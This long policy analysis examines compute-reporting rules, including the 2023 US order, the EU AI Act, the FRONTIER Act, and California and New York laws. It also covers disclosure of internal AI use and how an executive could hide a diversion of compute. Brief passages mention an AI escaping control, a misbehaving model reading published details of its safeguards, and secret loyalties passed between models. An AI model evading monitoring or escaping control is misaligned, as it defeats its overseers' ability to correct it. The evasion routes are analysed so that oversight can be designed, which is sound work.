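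These are good reasons for a country to want some of its own compute, but *Sovereign AI* points out that sovereignty is a matter of degree, so a government need not own everything. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* describes options ranging from full domestic ownership to enough capacity to keep essential services running in a crisis. A country that chose the smaller capacity would gain much of the independence while concentrating less compute in its government's hands.

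The argument for public control should distinguish control by a government from control by the public. A state that hosts data centres gains power over the companies in them, but its citizens gain power over the state only if somebody independent can find out how officials use the machines. Some public systems already allow this. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, awards computing time after expert review and publishes lists of successful projects. A security service could not publish such a list, but it could keep one and show it to an auditor with security clearance whom the head of government cannot dismiss.

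## Making compute owners report large clusters and training runs

A duty to check customers applies when someone buys or rents compute, whereas a reporting duty can apply without a transaction, when someone owns a large cluster or plans a large training run. It can therefore cover Google in its own data centre as well as a start-up in a rented one. Car owners similarly have to renew their registration for as long as they keep the car.

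Reporting gives officials information but does not by itself let them stop anything, so a company that reports a training run can normally go ahead with it. The company is the one party that knows what it is about to train, but because it is reporting on itself, officials need some way to check what it tells them.

### The 2023 order

President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 was the first full attempt at such a scheme. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties besides the reports on foreign cloud customers.

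One duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broad AI models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The companies had to regularly tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

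The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. The network condition separated machines that could train one model together from a building full of unrelated servers.

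When a developer rents its compute, the duties to report training runs and clusters fall on different companies. Anthropic would report a training run and Amazon would report the cluster, so officials could compare the two reports. Google, which owns its compute, would file both, so officials would still receive the reports but couldn't check one company's account against another's. The duty to report training runs would also have continued to apply to xAI when it moved from rented chips to its own.

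### What it takes to reach the thresholds

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of an H100. The number of chips in a reportable cluster is then:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

If the cluster runs at 40 per cent utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A training run at the reporting threshold takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

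The owner of such a cluster could therefore complete a reportable run every month. The 20,000 H100s on which xAI trained Grok 2 would need almost five months to complete one. That cluster would be too small to report, but the developer would still have to report the run. An owner with 100,000 chips would have to report the cluster even without training a large model on it.

The order did not specify the bit length of an operation, which makes a large difference to the count. When xAI opened Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s, its peak speed on 16-bit numbers was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1 per cent below the threshold. H100s are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training, so the cluster's 8-bit peak was almost twice the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would have preferred the 16-bit count.

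An owner could also stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over several sites. Five data centres with 90,000 chips each would hold 450,000 chips in total, and none would be a reportable cluster. The owner would still have to report any run above 10^26 operations, but officials would not learn its total compute from the cluster reports.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

BIS got its first answers from a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

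Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, to say whether they planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that had filed a notice and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

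A company planning in March to start training in August would therefore have told BIS by 15 April, well before the run began. But a company could have decided on a run just after one deadline and finished it before the next. A cluster at the threshold could have completed three 29-day runs in that time. In its introduction to the proposal, BIS said that reports would also cover activities in the quarter just ended, so officials would have heard about these runs afterwards. The draft regulation was less clear about past runs, since it told companies to list activities planned for the following six months.

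BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, so an owner could not have avoided reporting just by splitting linked machines between two buildings. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also specified that computing speeds should be "without sparsity", because chipmakers often advertise a higher speed that chips reach only when they can skip many of the calculations. The proposal still did not set a bit length.

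The draft regulation's wording could have let owners stop reporting large clusters they were still running. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which describes getting a cluster rather than having it. An owner that built a cluster, reported it and then used it only for inference and smaller training runs would seemingly have had no new activity to declare, and could have stopped filing after seven such quarters. The draft required BIS to ask about models and their safety, but left it to decide whether to ask for a cluster's size and location.

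The proposal applied to US citizens and residents, people in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. That would have covered a data centre in Malaysia that Google ran through a branch, but perhaps not one held by a separate Malaysian subsidiary. The definition of a company covered universities and research centres but did not name government agencies. A private contractor that ran a national laboratory might have had to report the laboratory's cluster, while an intelligence agency with its own machines probably would not.

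The legal basis helps explain this gap. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey American industry to find out whether it can supply the national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software would soon build these models into their products, so officials needed to know how many companies could produce the models and how reliable the models were. Officials surveying the government's suppliers for that purpose have little reason to examine the government itself.

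The act also lets officials demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Before BIS published its proposal, Heim and colleagues complained that neither the order nor the EU's planned AI law had developed practical ways to use such powers, for example through random inspections.

### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never became final. The scheme therefore produced one survey and no regular reports. The survey went to model developers, so BIS may have heard little from companies that owned large clusters but did not train large models. The answers are also nearly three years old and describe an industry with far less compute than today's.

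The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that gives BIS its survey powers. A future administration could send out another survey without a new AI law if those powers were still in force. Congress has to renew most of them every few years.

The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order. The Biden administration used a compute threshold again to decide which model weights the AI Diffusion Rule would control, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That rule is gone too, but California and New York have since written 10^26 into their own AI laws, and a bill in Congress uses the same figure. Nobody has revived the federal duty to report clusters, which was the part of the order aimed most directly at owners.

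### Other duties in Europe and Congress

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Two U.S. bills would impose related duties: the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on developers of the most powerful models, and the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on operators of large AI data centres.

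| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Environmental Impacts Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers and cluster owners | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for larger companies | Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts |
| What | Training runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Models on release, safety incidents, risks of internal use, company ownership | Environmental impacts |
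| When | Every quarter | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing they will | At release; within 72 hours of learning of an incident; quarterly and yearly for larger companies | Every year |
| To whom | Commerce Department | European Commission | Commerce Department, with some reports public | Environmental Protection Agency, with most of the content public |
| Government-owned compute | Agencies not named | Counts only if the public body offers its model to others | Agencies not named; lawful federal activity excluded from the risks covered | Could count, since the bill covers any facility above the threshold |
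| Status in December 2026 | Revoked; proposal never final | In force | In committee | In committee |

#### The EU's notification duty

The European duty is the only one of the four in force. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no "systemic risk" despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

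The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and about half the estimated compute of GPT-4's training run. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example above would reach it in less than three days. The duty applies regardless of who owns the chips, so Google gets no exemption for using its own. But it depends on a developer placing its model on the European market. A company that kept a model entirely for its own use might have nothing to notify, and neither would a government that trained one for its own security service. The Commission learns about models one at a time and receives no list of the clusters a company owns.

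#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan, a legislative tracking site, lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

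Any company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would count as a "frontier developer". It would have to publish a report on each new model at release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would then also have to publish its safety procedures, hire an outside auditor every year and regularly summarise the risks of using its models internally. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety work at least every six months.

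The bill does not require anyone to report a cluster or to announce a training run before it starts. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the register would mostly contain the kind of information found in a KYC file: names, addresses, contacts and owners. For a publicly traded company, it would list only owners with a stake of at least 50 per cent, and many such companies have none. Officials would receive a fairly detailed account of how a company manages its risks, but almost no information about how much compute it has.

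Unlike the 2023 order, the bill includes a way to stop an owner. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The orders would bind companies that run their own data centres as well as those that rent.

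However, the power may not cover the misuse that Forethought describes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to create weapons, committing cyberattacks or violent or financial crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An AI system that quietly helped its company's chief executive gain political power would be under human direction, and might hurt nobody. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it would largely not cover a president whose government was acting within the law.

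#### The data-centre bill

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would gather facts about the buildings that house dangerous models, though it is not about the models themselves. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in the House as H.R. 9183 on 8 June 2026, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says the bill covers any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary, but the new bill would let the Environmental Protection Agency penalise an operator whose report was more than six months late. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty.

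Twenty thousand H100s and their immediate housings draw about 25 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt site could hold at most 40,000, and fewer once cooling is included. Forty thousand H100s would be about 40 per cent of the 2023 order's cluster threshold. The bill would therefore cover smaller sites than the order did, including many owned by companies with no plans to train a frontier model. Grouping connected facilities would also make it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a site in two.

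Operators would have to report the "full range of environmental impacts", which would presumably include electricity use. An analyst could use a site's annual electricity consumption to estimate the most computing it could have done. A site that supplied its H100s with 50 megawatts all year could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, enough for five runs at the American threshold. The analyst could not tell from this estimate whether the operator had trained five models or only answered customers' questions. But most of the report would be public, so researchers and journalists could use it too, whereas only officials would have read the reports required by the 2023 order.

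Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, would make operators report each year to their state on data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. Sponsors of the environmental bills would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the bills have some chance of progress there because the Democrats take control of the House in January and Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

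### Thresholds and better algorithms

Critics of training thresholds point out that a fixed number goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years from now. Its developer would still have to notify the European Commission, but the training run would be far below the American threshold. Specialised models can be below that threshold from the start. The order set a lower threshold for biological models to address this, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that one.

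The usual reply is that officials can change the threshold. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its own. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs. It would require a review every two years that accounts for better algorithms, but if the review found that dangerous models now took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, only Congress could lower the threshold to include them.

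Falling prices create the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold each year. In 2024 BIS thought virtually no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed that level a year later. Raising the threshold would exempt companies whose use of compute is no longer unusual, so the FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold but not lower it solves this problem but not the other.

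Better algorithms weaken a cluster threshold less than a training-run threshold. They let an owner do more with the same chips, but a company with a million chips is still far above the threshold and has much more capacity than one with a thousand. If the aim is to know who could run an enormous AI workforce, that capacity matters more than the size of any one model. Faster chips do affect a cluster threshold, since fewer of them are needed to reach 10^20 operations per second. If the threshold is set in megawatts instead, faster chips let owners do more computing without crossing it, because a 50-megawatt site can do more with each new generation.

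### One training run among many

A more serious weakness is that developers use only part of their compute for final training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, so a report on one run of that size would cover about half a per cent of DeepMind's compute for the year. A rule on training runs would not require DeepMind to report the rest, which would go to experiments, other models and inference.

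Lawmakers can recover some of this by counting more of the compute behind each model. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and another 6 × 10^25 to refine the model afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The 2024 proposal also counted refinement as training, but it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so a company could have argued that these were two smaller runs. The European Commission's guidelines go further than either by counting compute that a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

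No definition of a training run will cover inference, however. If an executive diverted 1 per cent of DeepMind's compute to run finished models, no training total would rise. A cluster report would include the chips involved, but only as part of a much larger figure that the diversion would not change. Cluster reports can show officials how much compute a company has, which they need to know before they can ask how the company divides it.

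### Small companies and the size of the developer

The frequent objection that reporting paperwork falls hardest on small companies is weak against the 2024 proposal. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs nearly $400 million at $5.60 per chip-hour. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

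The objection will grow stronger if computing gets much cheaper and the thresholds stay the same. The environmental bill could also affect smaller companies sooner, since 50 megawatts is not unusual for a new data centre.

Another way to protect small companies is to base the duty on the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to a measure such as their annual spending on AI research and development. This would also help with the other two criticisms, because a company could not escape regulation by training a more efficient model, and its duties could cover everything it does with AI, including experiments and the use of models it never releases.

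The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, defends the spending test as a way to focus on a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid the test by splitting into subsidiaries. But it applies the test only to companies that have already crossed 10^26 FLOP. A company that spent billions of dollars on many models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would have no duties under the bill.

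A spending test would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. Regulators could keep a compute threshold too, so that either high spending or a large training run would trigger the requirements. The FRONTIER Act requires both, plus the revenue test, before its stricter duties apply.

A revenue threshold can miss the owners who worry Forethought most. A laboratory with rich investors could spend $5 billion on its own chips, train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and use it only internally. If it and its affiliates had sold almost nothing, it would not count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and would not have to register or report on its internal use. A government laboratory would have no revenue either, though it might spend enormous sums on chips and electricity. To cover such owners, a rule would have to measure their spending or the compute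 they hold.

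## Making compute owners report inference and internal use

Officials can learn from a report on a training run that a company has built a powerful model, but not who uses the model afterwards, for what, or how many copies they run. Those copies would make up the AI workforce that Forethought fears a leader could command. A compute owner may not even need to train a model, since it can download one that another developer has published and run it on its own chips.

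### A million copies at once

The compute a model needs to produce text depends mainly on its active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Leading developers rarely publish the first number, so it is only an assumption. Suppose also that the owner gives the model 10^19 FLOP per second of effective compute, meaning the speed its chips reach in practice. Then:

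FLOP per token = 2 × 10^11

tokens per second = 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7

copies = 5 × 10^7 ÷ 50 = 1,000,000

A copy here means one stream of work, such as an AI agent working on one task. The model's weights may fill a few dozen chips, but at this rate those chips run more than a thousand streams at once.

A month of this work, or about 2.6 million seconds, takes about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in American proposals and laws. The copies would need 116 days to pass that threshold, and even then the owner would have no training run to report.

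At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^19 FLOP per second requires about 25,000 H100s, or 1.6 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind. Utilisation is often lower during inference, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At 10 per cent, the owner would need 100,000 H100s. Agents also use compute to read. If each copy read ten tokens for every one it wrote, and the system could not reuse earlier computation, the same 10^19 FLOP per second would support only about 90,000 copies.

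A million is therefore an optimistic figure for 25,000 chips, and a copy may not be as useful as an employee. But copies run around the clock, so even 90,000 of them work as many hours as 380,000 people on a 40-hour week.

At $5.60 per chip-hour, renting 25,000 H100s costs about $100 million a month. The customer would leave a contract and invoices as evidence, while an executive who reassigned chips already owned by the company might leave only an entry in the company's scheduling software.

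### Laws that wait for a release

Most AI rules take effect when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product regulation, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then exposes the public to it by selling it. But an AI company can use a model for important internal work for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

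Employees often have more freedom with a model than customers do. They may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request, or let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect such a system towards harmful goals. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because an internal system has no customers to complain about it or independent researchers to test it.

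The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, and would bar developers that did not comply from deploying their models. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that used its model only internally. Officials also could not request anything from a company they did not know was covered.

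The EU AI Act may go further. Kwon and Casper argue that it probably covers a model that a company uses internally in Europe, because it treats supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service. Nobody has tested that reading. Even if it is right, the EU's code of practice ties the most detailed reports to placing a model on the market, so for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

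These gaps would matter more if developers stopped releasing their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

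The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether researchers can fix the problem. Neither company has announced a policy of keeping models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the models exist, and an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping such a model inside the company would make it harder for criminals to misuse. It would also give a small group of people exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup. Duties triggered by a release would not apply, so officials would depend on whatever the law required about internal use.

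### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws that cover internal use. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its text is available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley describes the act's final form in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

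The main duties in both laws fall on "large frontier developers". Such a company has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition applies regardless of who owns the chips. It probably covers all five developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated, including those that run their own data centres. It leaves out a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, and any company that only runs models other people trained.

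A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

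| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
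| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, with renewal at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | For employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | None |

Both laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

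These requirements improve on rules that apply only once a model is released, but officials would still learn little from them about who is using a company's compute. Neither law requires the quarterly summary to state how much compute went to internal use, how many copies ran or who controlled them. Kwon and Casper add that officials receive a summary without the underlying test results, so they have to accept the company's description of its own systems. A model may also change a great deal between summaries. The company decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures, so it could make many small changes and treat each as too minor.

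Neither law defines "extensively". Lawmakers could have measured extensive use by computing power, by the number of employees involved or by how much the company relies on the results. A million copies of a model working for one executive would be extensive by the first measure but perhaps not by the second. Even if a company's use counted as extensive, the company would only have to review its own safeguards, as described in its framework.

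Both laws define catastrophic risk almost exactly as the FRONTIER Act does, so an executive's use of AI to plan a quiet rise to political power might not count as one. In that case, the company would have no assessment to summarise.

California's whistleblower rules are better suited to misconduct at the top. A large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company and must share those reports with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer accused in it. Covered employees can also report directly to the state's attorney general. But the rules cover only employees with formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. An engineer who schedules jobs in a data centre probably has no such responsibility, yet might be the first to notice something odd. Other California law protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but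 an executive's private use of compute may not be a breach.

New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that trained a model in Texas and ran it only there would have no duties under the law. The law also excludes public agencies by defining a "person" as nongovernmental, and it exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. New York and California both exclude lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk, and California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Governments that run models on their own compute therefore escape these laws almost entirely, even though neither law has a national-security exclusion like the EU's.

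New York's RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could arguably use that power to require figures on internal compute without another law, though a developer might challenge the requirement in court. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in that state's law every year, but it can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to create any new duty to report compute.

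### What researchers would add

Several proposals would specify what the state laws leave vague. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions about internal models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards on them and the company's governance. It recommends that developers answer them every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

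They apply these questions to any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only models the developer keeps in-house. The advantage of the broader definition is that a company can't take a model out of scope by also selling it to the public.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a reporting standard that companies could use to comply with rules in California, New York and the EU. Developers would report whether their AI systems have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm by misbehaving, and whether their employees have the same to cause harm by misusing those systems. If a new system seriously undermined a company's earlier argument that its internal use was safe, the company would have 14 days to submit a full update.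 Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

Forethought's proposal is the shortest of these. In its 2025 report on coups, Forethought calls for openness about users, purposes and compute, above all for AI research and military work, but does not provide a reporting form for companies to fill in.

| | Compute | Tasks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
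| California and New York laws | No figure required | No list required | No list required |
| Charnock and colleagues | Share of internal inference that goes to models used for privileged tasks | Kinds of task, and how long models work without human direction | Approximate number with access, their seniority and any access tiers |
| Delaney and colleagues | Inference spending on AI research, compared with researchers' salaries; compute for experiments designed by AI and by people | Main uses, especially in high-stakes decisions | Approximate number at each level of access, and number who can use versions with fewer safety filters |
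| Forethought | Amount behind each use | Purpose of each use | Who is using the systems |

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published another framework, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group had already proposed binding federal safety standards in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), where it argued that there is no transparency if only the leading laboratories can tell whether such standards still keep up with the technology.

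The October framework concerns one of the most important internal uses, which is using AI to develop the next model. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading laboratories disclosed in September that AI was increasingly building its own next version. Forethought fears that an executive could use that process to pass secret loyalties from one model to the next. A description of AI's part in development would at least show outside experts where to look for such misuse.

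### A private use of 1 per cent

The earlier example of a secret 1 per cent diversion can test these proposals. Suppose this time that the head of a company with as much compute as Google DeepMind diverts the chips. On the assumptions above, they could run about 600,000 copies. The executive uses them to study officials, draft messages and plan a route to political power, and tells nobody else in the company why.

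Charnock and colleagues come close to measuring this, but their figure is a ratio, the share of internal inference compute that goes to models used for privileged tasks. Suppose the company normally uses 20 per cent of its compute for internal inference, and 90 per cent of that goes to such models. If the executive used another 1 per cent of the company's compute to run one of them, the reported share would rise from 90 per cent (18 out of 20) to 90.5 per cent (19 out of 21). No regulator would investigate such a small change. A list of people with access would not help much either, since anyone would expect the chief executive to be on it.

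Charnock and colleagues also pick four disclosures for companies that will not make all 15. These cover how the company monitors models for worrying behaviour, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply and how much human experts review changes to training. The short list is a sensible choice for detecting a misbehaving model, but it omits compute and access, which makes it a poor choice for detecting misconduct by executives.

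The measures from Delaney and colleagues focus on AI research, so their spending figures would not include political work. Their guide also covers only systems riskier than anything the company has released, so it might not cover an executive who ran 600,000 copies of a public model with its usual safeguards. Their section on insiders would reveal more, because it covers whether the company logs every interaction, looks for unusual patterns and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. Those controls could expose or stop an ordinary employee, but a chief executive might be able to switch them off. The regulator would also learn only that the company had such controls, not what the logs contained.

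DiMolfetta's description suggests that the October framework would miss this case too, because the executive is not developing a model. The framework would be more useful if the copies were secretly altering the company's next model.

Only Forethought's proposal would directly expose the diversion, because it links each user to a purpose and an amount of compute. A company could implement it with a quarterly report on all its compute. The report would give totals for training, customers and internal work, and list every person or team that used more than, say, 0.1 per cent of the company's compute. At DeepMind's scale that limit is about 1,600 H100-equivalents, which is too high to affect most employees but only a tenth of what the executive would use.

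The entries would have to add up to the capacity in the company's cluster report. Otherwise the executive could leave out the 1 per cent. The company would also have to account for chips that were idle or under repair, because the executive might hide the 1 per cent among them.

An executive could also divide the work among a dozen accounts or label it "model evaluation". Software agents make this easier, because one agent can start hundreds of others under different names. The compute owner's report would need to identify the person who first ordered each job. Forethought recommends that companies log and review how people use AI over many sessions, along with each user's role, since one session may look harmless. Reviewers could then at least compare a job's label with the logs.

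The executive might instead disguise the work as a sale by setting up a shell company and opening a customer account. Ordinary know-your-customer rules would then apply to the transaction, and a check on the shell company's ownership might reveal who was behind it. Customer checks and internal-use reports would therefore each cover one way of avoiding the other.

### Measuring inference without counting runs

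Regulators can't simply apply a training threshold to an "inference run", because a training run begins, ends and produces a model, while inference is often continuous. If an executive gives an agent one instruction and it starts a hundred more agents that work for a week, the company could count this as one run, a hundred runs or several million separate answers. A rule that exempted small runs would encourage the company to count each answer separately.

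The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make success more likely. The chips run inference to produce the attempts, though the purpose is training. If training and inference had separate reporting rules, a company could put this compute under whichever heading required less disclosure. Reporting all compute together reduces the incentive to do this, because reclassifying compute does not change the total.

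Compute is easier to count over a fixed period. Kwon and Casper suggest limits on cumulative inference compute as one way to decide when duties begin. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP per month, the million copies would cross it on the twelfth day. About 385,000 copies could run all month without reaching it.

Such a limit does not measure danger directly. The same compute could run ten times as many copies of a model with 10^10 active parameters, and that model might be just as capable if the developer had found better algorithms. A popular chatbot could cross the limit by answering harmless questions. Kwon and Casper suggest looking instead at what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with fewer safeguards. Those tests are more closely related to the risk, but officials would depend on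 the company to describe its systems honestly. A regulator could combine the approaches by using compute to decide which uses the company must report, and then asking about their purpose.

Chip-hours would probably work better than FLOP for the report, because they require no estimate of utilisation. Charnock and colleagues would accept FLOP, chip-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. But an average can hide a short burst. Someone who used 15 per cent of the compute for two days would be reported as using 1 per cent over the month, and someone who stopped a month before the report would not appear at all. A quarterly account should therefore cover the whole quarter and give each large user's peak as well as the total.

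### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons not to publish such accounts. Competitors could infer from a sudden change in how a developer divides its compute that it had started training a new model, months before release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that rivals who saw a developer devote more compute to internal AI research might feel they had to do the same. They recommend giving the public only general summaries, sometimes after a delay, and sending the details to regulators or outside assessors under confidentiality agreements.

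The objection is much weaker if the report is confidential. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans before selling a medicine, and that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. A compute report would also reveal less than either of these. For example, it could state that a team used 2 per cent of the company's chips for three months, but leave out the team's code, data and results.

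California and New York already exempt internal-use summaries from their public-records laws and limit which officials may see them. More detailed accounts would be more valuable to steal. A list of the people who control the most compute would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe or threaten, and details of a company's monitoring would help an insider avoid it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read published information about their safeguards.

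The annex could also replace most names with job titles, but it should name the few people above the 0.1 per cent limit, since the report is meant to reveal who they are.

Cost is a smaller problem. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. Developers already track their chips closely because computing is one of their largest expenses.

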